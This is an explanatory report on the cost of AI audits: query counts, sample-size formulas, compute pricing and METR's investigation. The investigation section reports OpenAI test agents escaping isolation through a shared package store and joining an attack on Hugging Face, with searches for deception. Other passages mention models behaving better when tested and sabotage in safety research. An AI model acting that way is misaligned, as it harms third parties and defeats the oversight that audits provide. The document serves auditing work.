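# Measuring and reporting the cost of AI auditing methods

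## What an AI audit uses up, and who bears the cost

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system or its developer, against a stated question or standard, by someone who did not build the system. An auditor might ask whether hiring software treats two groups of applicants alike, or whether an AI company follows its own safety rules, and some laws now require such checks. An audit uses test inputs, computing power and skilled people's time, and it takes weeks. It also needs access to things the developer usually keeps private. The cost of an audit is the value of all this, whoever supplies it. Outsiders can seldom work out that cost. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, that little is public about specific audits, largely because of the contracts behind them.

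*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey covering 341 academic audit studies, defines an audit more narrowly. An audit must have a specific target, an expectation to judge it against, and the aim of holding someone accountable. The auditor must also be independent, though employees of the same company can qualify if they work separately from the engineers. An evaluation is broader and includes any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. Most audits contain evaluations, and many add interviews and document review. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. An auditor may do some red teaming, and a developer may do it without an auditor.

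### From the question to the report

For example, a company might sell software for screening job applicants, and an auditor might want to know whether its model (the target model) favours one group over another. Birhane and colleagues divide audits into four stages, and this audit would go through all of them.

The auditor begins by settling what harm to look for and who might suffer it. That takes people's hours and some calendar time, and no computing at all. Next comes the standard. It could be as loose as a set of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. A simpler yardstick is the demographic parity gap, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use in one of their case studies:

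gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If the model recommends 60% of group A and 48% of group B, the gap is 12 percentage points. Someone, often a lawyer paid by the hour, still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

Before any testing, the auditor and the developer have to agree on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the usual levels:

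- **Black-box access:** the auditor can send inputs to the system and study the outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also gets a partial view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words.
- **White-box access:** the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer), and can train it further.

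They add "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Definitions of these labels vary. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, but Brundage and colleagues include it, so two auditors who both report white-box access may have seen quite different information.

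The hiring audit can work with black-box access, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. Even this access exposes the developer to risk, which nobody bills for. Goyal and colleagues, whose experiment tests how far more data or computing can substitute for access, point out that outsiders have used ordinary query access to extract training data and copy models.

The auditor then runs the test. One query is one input sent to the target model and the response it returns. *CAFÉ* (2025), which presents a method for probing a model from outside, used 480 queries for a plain comparison of rates between groups and between 6,240 and 31,200 for the fuller audit on the same 240 test cases. If the target is a language model, the provider bills by the token, roughly a short word or part of one, so a long query can cost many times as much as a short one. Producing the responses uses computing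 power, usually the developer's, and analysing them uses the auditor's. People also spend time preparing realistic applications, checking odd results and rerunning parts of the test.

The last stage is communication, which is easy to leave out of a budget. The auditor writes the report, the developer checks it for errors and confidential material, and the two may argue over wording. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could not publish its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text.

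Calendar time is hard to predict even for experienced auditors. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They then had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and later found gaps in the data. They went back twice, for six days in all between 29 July and 16 August, and published on 26 August.

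### How good the answer is

Spending on an audit is hard to judge without a measure of what the audit found. The detection rate is the share of a model's flaws that a method finds. A false alarm is a reported flaw that turns out not to be real. Suppose researchers plant ten flaws in a model and an auditor reports nine flaws, six of them real. The detection rate is 60%, and there are three false alarms, each of which somebody had to spend time ruling out. In an audit of a real product, nobody knows how many flaws there are to find, so detection rates generally come from test models with known flaws.

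Some audits produce an estimate or a suspicion score instead of a list of flaws. Goyal and colleagues score their estimates of the fairness gap by mean absolute error, and their detectors of lies and manipulated answers by AUROC.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the auditor's estimates and the true values, ignoring whether each estimate was too high or too low. If two models have true gaps of 0.10 and 0.20 and the auditor reports 0.12 and 0.16, the errors are 0.02 and 0.04, and the mean absolute error is 0.03.

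AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

### Cost and price

An audit's price, which is what the auditor charges, can be far below its cost. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free API credits for using OpenAI's models through their programming interface, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Three people worked on site over the six days, which comes to at most 18 person-days, not counting any analysis or writing done elsewhere. OpenAI's staff answered questions and collected data, and the company handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

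This is METR's normal arrangement. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* rules out payment to METR for such evaluations, though companies have provided access and tokens. METR is funded by donations, so donors paid for most of the investigators' time and OpenAI paid for the computing.

The $400,000 is what a customer would pay for the credits, and running the machines may have cost OpenAI less. But if the work displaced paying customers, the list price is closer to what OpenAI gave up.

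### Fixed and marginal cost

A fixed cost is what someone spends once to make a method usable. The marginal cost is what each further audit adds. If the fixed cost is F, the marginal cost is m and the method serves N audits, then

average cost per audit = F / N + m

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fixed cost F is $50,000 and the marginal cost m is $2,000 per audit. A single audit then costs $52,000, while fifty audits cost an average of $3,000 each. Reporting that the method "costs $2,000 per audit" could be true and still mislead a regulator who needs only one.

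The hiring audit could be done with almost no set-up by comparing two averages. Goyal and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate the gap. They first had to build 1,650 small classifiers, but after that each estimate needed only 4 to 100 queries.

Set-up doesn't always account for most of an audit's cost. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which tests whether apparent self-improvement in AI models is real or just measurement noise, reports that measurement infrastructure accounted for 13% of its total spending. Its three main audits cost $1,465 in total. Pilot runs costing $2 had already exposed four of the seven ways the measurements could go wrong, and several of the most important checks cost nothing because they reused existing records. Trimming set-up first just because it yields no findings of its own would be a mistake.

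Brundage and colleagues think automation and spreading infrastructure costs over time could make audits of whole companies cheaper. They also expect that higher stakes may justify more computing per audit, which could cancel the savings.

### Whose costs count

The following figures for the hiring audit are invented. The auditor's staff spend $20,000 worth of time on the audit. The auditor also buys $500 of queries from the developer, which cost the developer $500 to serve. The developer's staff spend $8,000 worth of time on the audit, and the developer pays a fee of $30,000.

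| Item | Cost to the auditor | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's staff time | $20,000 | – | $20,000 |
| Developer's staff time | – | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Queries | $500 | $0 after the auditor's payment | $500 |
| Audit fee | – | $30,000 | – |
| Total | $20,500 | $38,000 | $28,500 |

All three totals are correct. The cost to society is the value of all the resources used, so it excludes payments between the parties. Adding the auditor's total to the developer's would count the auditor's work twice, once as wages and again as part of the fee. If the developer donates the queries, the auditor's cost falls to $20,000 and the developer's rises to $38,500, while society's stays at $28,500.

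In practice, the developer's costs are the most likely to go unreported. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It thanked staff at each company for their "substantial effort" but gave no figure for it. Brundage and colleagues expect more demanding audits to require more capacity from both the company and the auditor. If so, a comparison based only on auditors' spending will most understate the cost of the methods that rely most on the developer's staff.

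Who pays also depends on the kind of auditor. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the audited company, even if it is an outside firm. The company usually pays for these audits. An "external" auditor has no such contract, picks its own targets, and typically struggles to get the information it needs. Its funding may come from a university, a charity or the taxpayer. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has £66 million a year in public funding. Audits can also harm people who aren't party to them, such as users whose private data leaks because too many people had access to it.

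### Why cost figures rarely compare

Audit costs are hard to compare, most obviously because audits answer different questions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of an automated audit of a 500-task benchmark (a standard test set for AI models) at $200 to $400. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for even the lightest of their proposed audits of a frontier system. The first audit looks for faults in a test, while the second looks for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards in an AI system, so the roughly thousandfold difference in cost doesn't show which method is better value.

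Audits with similar aims can count different costs. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), on making tests of AI models resemble real use, counts calls to the target model and to the models conducting the audit. It leaves out calls to the models that judge the results, treating them as measurement overhead. The paper also adjusts its costs for a fault in caching, which lets providers charge less for text they have already processed. In one configuration, the adjusted cost was between 0.43 and 0.81 of the measured spending, depending on the target, so at the low end the money spent was more than double the cost plotted. The adjustment is reasonable for predicting what a well-run audit would cost, but someone adding up past bills would want the measured spending.

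Hours raise the same difficulty. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), each human auditor had 90 minutes to investigate a research project, not counting time when experiments ran unattended or time spent writing up findings. They also started with two AI-generated audits and had no limit on computing. Ninety minutes is therefore a fair record of their active attention but far too low an estimate of what a complete audit takes.

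Papers don't even measure compute in the same way. Goyal and colleagues use the size of the auditor's analysis network, while *Phantom Gains* reports a metered bill in dollars, and neither measure converts directly into the other.

Donated resources widen the gaps because free inputs tend to go unrecorded. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI supplied, which was two versions of the model, its raw reasoning text, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. The post doesn't report the number of queries, the staff hours or the value of the access, so readers cannot work out what the evaluation cost METR or OpenAI.

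## Counting queries: how many tests a conclusion needs

The number of queries an audit needs depends mainly on how precise its conclusion has to be. An auditor who picks test inputs at random can calculate the number in advance with basic statistics. Choosing inputs more cleverly can reduce the number, sometimes drastically, but the size of a published reduction depends a lot on what the researchers compared their method with.

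### Estimating a gap between two groups

Take the hiring software again. The auditor sends the model n randomly chosen applications from each group. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of the two groups that the model would recommend if the auditor could test everyone. Each recommendation is a yes or a no, and its variance (a measure of spread) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's adds the two variances together:

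variance of the measured gap = [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n

The square root of this is the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. In about 95% of audits, the measured gap lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. Statisticians write this multiplier as z. If e is the margin of error the auditor will accept, then e has to equal z standard errors, and solving for n gives

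n per group = z² [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / e²

When both rates are near 50%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 770 queries per group. A margin of 1 point requires about 19,200 per group, 25 times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

A 5-point margin doesn't give the auditor a good chance of catching a 5-point gap. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the measured gap will come out below 5 about half the time, and the auditor will then be unable to rule out that the model is fair. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, add a term for this. With equal groups and an 80% chance of detection, their formula becomes

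n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (true gap − tolerated gap)²

This roughly doubles the requirement, to about 1,570 queries per group for a 5-point gap when the auditor tolerates none. The tolerated gap matters even more, because models close to the limit take far more queries to judge. Suppose the law allows a 5-point gap and the model recommends 60% of one group and 48% of the other. The gap exceeds the limit by 7 points, and about 780 queries per group are enough. If the true gap is only 6 points, it exceeds the limit by 1 point and the auditor needs around 39,000 per group.

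They also produce the least stable verdicts. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, which can slightly alter a model's outputs. Changing the settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained the 0.05 limit, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. The researchers made this split after the fact and the verdicts share records, so the comparison is suggestive rather than a formal test.

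The number of tests needed also depends on the fairness measure. Demographic parity uses every application, but measuring how often the model recommends *qualified* applicants uses only the qualified ones. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many samples for that kind of measure. Small groups may not have enough relevant cases. One comparison in *Same Model, Different People* rests on 43 hospital readmissions in one racial group and 31 in another. With rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 23 percentage points.

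Singh and colleagues recommend sampling each group in proportion to its standard deviation (the square root of its variance) rather than splitting the sample equally, so a group whose outcomes vary more gets more queries.

### Ruling out rare failures

Safety audits often look for something that hardly ever happens, and the auditor may see no failures at all. In that case the auditor can work out how surprising a clean record would be. If the true failure rate is p and the queries are independent, the chance that n in a row come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives

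(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent queries with no failures. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs about 47,000 queries.

Even a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 queries may not be strict enough, because a product that handles a million queries a day would still fail about 100 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model often handles orders of magnitude more queries in use than in testing, so tests can miss failures that will appear in use. Its method gives each test query a continuous risk score instead of a pass or fail, and extrapolates from the scores to the scale of real use. This takes orders of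 magnitude fewer queries than testing at that scale, but the forecast depends on the assumption that the trend continues, which the rule of three doesn't need.

A few hundred tests give only a rough estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper bound is more than nine times the lower.

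Published zeros can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges with 5 to 30 attempts at each. None of these counts can serve directly as n in the rule of three. A "0%" reported without counts is even less useful, because it may be rounded.

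### Choosing queries as the answers come in

Random sampling wastes queries on inputs whose answers the auditor could have predicted. Suppose the auditor knows that the hiring model recommends everyone who scores above some cutoff on a 100-point test, but doesn't know the cutoff. If the model rejects an applicant with 50 points, the auditor doesn't need to test anyone with fewer. The auditor can try 75 next and keep halving the range, which locates the cutoff to within a point after seven queries. Anyone who knows how scores are distributed in each group can then calculate the gap.

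*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. The auditor starts with a family of models that might include the target, and each answer eliminates the models that would have answered differently. The remaining models form the version space. At each step, the auditor calculates the largest and smallest fairness gaps among them. If the two are close enough, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. Otherwise, the auditor chooses the query that would leave the fewest further queries to make if its answer were the least helpful one.

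The baseline is random sampling, which needs on the order of 1/ε² queries for an error of ε. For simple linear models with d inputs and well-behaved data, actively learning the model takes on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries, which is far fewer when d is small and the auditor wants high precision. But these growth rates leave out the constants, so an auditor can't use them to calculate how many queries to budget for. The best version of the algorithm also takes too much computing to run in practice, though Yan and Zhang offer one that needs less computing and has similar guarantees.

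Language models don't come from a small, known family. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, get round this with BAFA, a method that uses a small language model as a stand-in for the large one. The gap they measure is the difference in AUROC between two groups, or how much better the target ranks cases from one group than from the other. BAFA works like this:

1. The auditor assembles a pool of texts with known correct answers and known groups (about 50,000 in the experiments), and queries the target on a handful of them.
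2. The auditor trains two copies of the small model. Both have to match the target's scores so far, but one makes the gap as large as it can and the other as small as it can.
3. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the current estimate.
4. The auditor queries the target on the 16 texts where the two copies disagree most, then returns to step 2.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate-speech classifier in which they had planted a large bias, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had to guess people's occupations from short biographies. Their main baseline was stratified sampling, random sampling that keeps the groups in proportion. They also combined stratified sampling with BAFA's way of estimating the gap. This comparison separates the benefit of better estimation from the benefit of better-chosen queries.

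| Target model and average error | Stratified sampling | Stratified sampling with BAFA's estimator | Full BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier, 0.02 | 5,956 queries | 457 | 144 |
| Hate-speech classifier, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The paper's headline result, a 41-fold reduction in queries, comes from the top row. The estimator cuts the queries by a factor of 13, and choosing them cleverly cuts them by a further factor of about 3. The baseline's query count is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. On the commercial model, at the looser target, BAFA saves only 64 queries.

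The counts show when the *average* error over 20 runs fell below the target error, so a single audit could still have a larger error. In one tuning experiment, between 56% and 88% of runs of this version of BAFA reached an error of 0.02 within their budget, depending on the settings. The auditor also can't always tell from the interval when to stop. The interval contained the true gap 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but only 33% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. The misses were small, about 0.01 on average, but Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the small model and the target model differ in design.

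BAFA uses fewer queries but more computing. Each run took roughly four to six hours on a graphics processor, so saving 64 cheap queries would rarely be worth it. The labelled pool also costs money unless it already exists. Auditing more than two groups is harder still because the auditor needs reliable information about each group, as *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) notes.

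### Stopping early

An auditor who uses random sampling can still save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But running a standard test every hundred queries and stopping at the first significant result doesn't work, because the test limits false alarms to 5% only if the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand. Every extra look is another chance for a false alarm. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about ordinary confidence intervals.

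Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve the problem with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model is unfair. Before each pair of applications, one from each group, the gambler uses past results to choose a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5. The model's answers then change the gambler's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (answer for group A − answer for group B)]

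If yes counts as 1, no counts as 0 and the stake is 0.4, the gambler gains 40% when the model recommends only the applicant from group A, loses 40% when it recommends only the one from group B, and otherwise breaks even. If the model is fair, wins and losses balance on average whatever the stake, so the expected wealth stays at $1 and the chance that it *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check the wealth after every pair and declare the model unfair once the wealth reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

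With true rates of 60% and 48%, the best stake is about 0.24, and an auditor who knew this would need a little over 200 pairs on average. A fixed sample with an 80% chance of catching the same gap takes about 270 applications per group. In practice the auditor has to learn the stake during the test, which reduces the advantage over a fixed sample. The larger benefit is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the gap in advance. The test detects a very unfair model quickly, and the expected number of pairs grows roughly with 1/gap² as the gap shrinks, much as it does for a fixed sample.

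Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how often chance alone would produce such a large gap. They ran these tests on successive batches of credit, census and insurance data. With a correction for repeated looks, the permutation tests were nearly always slower than betting at the same false-alarm rate. Without the correction, they were occasionally faster, but only with very high false-alarm rates. The paper gives no single percentage for the saving in tests, which would vary with the gap and the batch size.

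If the model is fair, the wealth in a betting test usually hovers around $1 and the test never ends. This is awkward for regulators, because running out of budget without an alarm doesn't prove that the model is fair. An auditor who has to certify fairness needs a test designed for that purpose.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use similar bets in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* to decide when a developer has seen enough kinds of failure. Their gambler bets that the next test won't reveal a new kind, and testing stops when the gambler's wealth is high enough to show that the chance of one is below a chosen threshold. They tried this on real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. Getting the chance of a new kind below 10%, with 95% confidence, took an average of 3,045 sessions, which is a lot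 of testing for a modest assurance. Their bound was still tighter than the standard estimates they compared it with, including one that is valid only if the developer checks the results once.

### What CAFÉ's extra queries bought

One test may need fewer queries than another only because it checks something easier. *CAFÉ* checks whether a developer has really removed a feature's influence from a model. Deleting the feature isn't enough, because it can still affect predictions through related features, as when a lender deletes an applicant's address but keeps the commuting distance. CAFÉ changes the feature, works out how the related features would change with it, and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

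The full audit took 6,240 to 31,200 queries on its 240 test cases. The statistical parity test, which simply compares rates, took 480. SHAP, a popular method for scoring how much each feature matters, would have needed about 2.5 million for the same cases.

Accuracy was the share of feature pairs in which a method correctly identified the more influential feature, so guessing scores 0.5. The full audit scored 0.936 and 0.951 on two standard benchmarks. Capped at 25,000 queries, it scored 0.914 and 0.875, still 0.13 to 0.24 higher than the parity test. SHAP reached 0.60 with up to 100,000 queries. Extra queries couldn't have helped the parity test, because it already used every test case.

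The difference was larger for detecting failures. CAFÉ caught all 60 faulty models on each benchmark with no false alarms. The parity test caught 18% on one benchmark, where it also raised false alarms on 40% of the clean models, and none on the other. Parity is still useful for a hiring audit, where the auditor wants to know the gap in rates itself. CAFÉ also used a map of which features affect which others and data for estimating those effects, neither of which parity needs.

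The upper figure for CAFÉ overstates how many queries a basic check needs. It includes queries for an optional diagnosis of how the feature still influences the model, and queries to the model from before the removal. Leaving out the diagnosis cut the queries needed to score every feature by 81% on one benchmark and 92% on the other.

### What to count

Auditors should define what they count as one query. In CAFÉ, a query is a single prediction, but Li and colleagues count a whole session with a coding agent, which can include many calls to the model and to other software. Their 3,045 sessions could easily involve more model calls than CAFÉ's 31,200 predictions. Queries to language models also differ in length, so calculating their cost requires the number of tokens as well as the number of queries.

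The number of different prompts matters as much as the total number of responses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each model, but from only 90 prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so each repeat adds less information than a new prompt would. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction, where m is the number of responses per cluster of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between them:

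effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With clusters of 25, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 29% of its nominal size. The 30,000 clean queries from the rule of three would then count as about 8,800 independent ones, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 2,900. If the 9,000 responses from 90 prompts had the same correlation, they would count as about 830. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when the scores in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

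Repeating a prompt is still useful for measuring how reliably it causes a problem. In one of the four flagged Claude 2 cases, about half of the sampled responses had the problem. But the total number of responses doesn't show how many different situations the auditor tried.

Pilot queries belong in the count too. The sample-size formulas need a rough estimate of each group's rate, which often comes from a small pilot study. Singh and colleagues warn that letting a pilot shape the main study can bias the result. They recommend pooling the estimates from both, which makes the pilot part of the audit. Tuning is similar, since an auditor with an unfamiliar target might have to repeat some of it. Hartmann and colleagues used 828 hours of GPU time over 196 runs, some of them to find good settings.

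Grading, or deciding whether each response is a failure, can cost more than the queries themselves. Using an AI model as the grader saves labour but introduces errors. Li and colleagues tested two ways of allowing for those errors, compared with a baseline of 3,045 sessions that all had reliable labels. The first needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. Leaving aside the cost of the AI grader, this saves money only if a reliable label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as running a session. The second needed 3,297 reliable labels and 6,291 sessions, which is more of both than the baseline.

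All these calculations also assume that the model treats test queries like any others. If it can recognise a test and behaves better during one, 30,000 clean answers put an upper bound on its failure rate in tests but provide little evidence about the rate in use. More queries of the same kind won't help, and the auditor may need deeper access to the model.

The developer can also change the model after the audit. Yan and Zhang describe a case in which a random sample estimates the gap accurately but covers only half of one group. The developer could then switch to a model that gives the same answers on that half and different ones on the rest, shifting the true gap by up to 50 points. Yan and Zhang show how to choose queries so that every model in the known family that fits the recorded answers has nearly the same gap, but this can take more queries than estimating the gap once.

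## Pricing compute: tokens, agent runs and processor time

Once an auditor knows how many tests to run, working out the computing bill is mostly multiplication. The harder part is remembering everything that belongs in it. Many audits now test AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. For these audits the formula is

compute cost = runs × repeats × (model + grading + sandbox) + processor hours × hourly price

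where the model's cost for each run is

fresh input tokens × fresh price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

"Runs" is the number of different test cases, and "repeats" is how many times the auditor tries each one. Input is the text the model reads. Cached input is text that the provider kept from an earlier call and charges less for. Output is the text the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer, which providers generally bill for even if they hide it. Grading covers calls to an AI grader. A sandbox is an isolated computer where the agent can act without damaging anything. The last term covers work on processors the auditor rents or owns, where nobody bills by the token.

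### What one run costs

Suppose a provider charges $5 per million fresh input tokens, $0.50 per million cached ones and $25 per million output tokens. These prices are illustrative. An agent's run uses 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens:

(0.2 × $5) + (1.8 × $0.50) + (0.05 × $25) = $1.00 + $0.90 + $1.25 = $3.15

Without caching, the same run costs $11.25. (Some providers charge extra for putting text into the cache, which both figures leave out.)

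The cached share is as high as 90% because the software around the model typically resends the whole history at every step. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 10,000 tokens, the model reads 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2.1 million tokens, and only 200,000 of them are new.

Long runs therefore cost disproportionately more. With 40 steps, the input rises to 8.2 million tokens. If the output doubles, the cost rises from $3.20 to $8.40 with perfect caching, and from $11.75 to $43.50 without caching. An auditor who sets a budget from a few short pilot runs will probably run out of money.

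The next table scales the $3.15 run up to 1,000 test cases with five repeats each. The grader reads 200,000 fresh tokens and writes 2,000 per run, at the same prices as before. The sandbox runs for two hours at an invented $0.10 an hour.

| Item | Per run | 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | $3.15 | $15,750 |
| Grading model | $1.05 | $5,250 |
| Sandbox | $0.20 | $1,000 |
| Total | $4.40 | $22,000 |

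If caching failed, the total would be $62,500. Grading adds a third to the cost of the model, so a study that leaves out its judges' calls, as the evaluation realism study did, can substantially understate its cost.

Methods that inspect a model's activations usually can't run through a service that sells tokens, because the service returns only text. The auditor needs processors that can hold the model, and the cost is the number of processors times the hours times the hourly price. Auditors who train their own models calculate their costs the same way. The 828 GPU-hours that Hartmann and colleagues used for BAFA would cost $2,070 at an illustrative $2.50 an hour, or about $11 for each of the 196 runs. Rented processors cost the same when idle, so badly organised code can double the bill for the same audit.

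### Two published bills

The automated auditor described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* costs $200 to $400 per 500 tasks, or about $0.60 per task at the midpoint. It uses two agents in sequence. The first collects a benchmark's files and puts them into a standard form, and the second inspects each task for unclear instructions, broken software environments and unfair grading. The researchers ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which would cost about $21,000 at the midpoint rate.

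At 60 cents a task, auditing all 1,145,824 tasks in one reasoning benchmark would have cost nearly $700,000, so the audit covered only 200 of them. That price excludes the time people spend checking the results. Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major faults, or 91% counting partly correct findings.

The auditor can also read records of other agents attempting each task. Across eight benchmarks, it flagged major faults in 8.5% more tasks with these records than when it read only the task files. A developer who already has the records can ignore the cost of producing them, but an outsider who has to produce them might spend more on the attempts than on the audit.

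Sampling accounted for most of the cost of *Phantom Gains*, the study of apparent self-improvement. The researchers trained a small language model in three rounds, partly on its own answers, and wanted to know which problems it had learned to solve and which it could no longer solve. A single answer per problem was too noisy to show this. When they tested the same untrained model twice on 200 maths problems, 7.5% of the verdicts changed.

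They therefore drew 128 answers per problem at each checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. Their three test sets contain 1,423 problems, so testing one model on all of them before training and after each round takes about 729,000 answers. One training method, which kept the answers that agreed with a majority vote, needed only about 6,000 answers to choose from, so testing the model took roughly 120 times as many answers as training it.

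The study spent $399 on seven controls against false conclusions. Repeating the training with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance elements of a run) accounted for $282 of this. The comparison between methods depended on these repeats. With only one seed, the researchers would have concluded that one method destroyed fewer abilities than another. Across seeds, a single method's ratio of problems lost to problems gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, so the same method could look clearly beneficial or clearly harmful depending on the seed.

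Capping the length of answers can also save money, since output tokens are the most expensive kind, but it can distort results. In this study, a fixed cap made the most effective training method look like the most destructive one, because the model's style of answering had changed and the cap cut answers off. Recording how often answers were cut off added no cost.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

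Costs rise quickly when AI agents produce the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

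Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They worked from 1.2 million entries on the message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 55 hours to read one million tokens.

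The investigators therefore used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI supplied the credits and, during each later visit, raised the rate limit, the maximum number of tokens the investigators could process per minute.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Rate limit per minute | Main searches for particular behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later 285 | 40 million tokens | samples of 10 to 30 transcripts |
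| 5–6 August | about 285 | 180 million tokens | eight searches of the whole set |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 400 million tokens | twelve searches of the whole set |

In each full search, the model read every transcript, picked out passages that showed a behaviour such as deceiving humans, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated passages and wrote reports. METR estimates that this work used about $400,000 in credits. It gives no breakdown by task, and OpenAI redacted some of the quantitative detail about the transcripts, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the cost.

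A rough calculation still shows how it could get so large. Suppose the average transcript had 4 million tokens (an invented figure) and the illustrative prices above applied. Searching 1,300 transcripts once would mean reading 5.2 billion tokens, which would cost $26,000, excluding the model's output. Twelve searches would cost $312,000, or about $55,000 if the last eleven could read cached text. Asking all twelve questions in one reading would be cheaper still, though the model might answer each less carefully.

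The rate limit mattered as much as the money. At 40 million tokens a minute, twelve such searches would take 26 hours, most of a two-day visit, compared with under three hours at 400 million. An auditor with plenty of credits and a low rate limit could easily leave with most of the credits unspent.

Some of the spending was on repeated work. After the second visit, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant agents' activity. Once METR had the larger set, it redid all its graphs and most of its analysis. A more complete set at the start would probably have saved credits and a visit.

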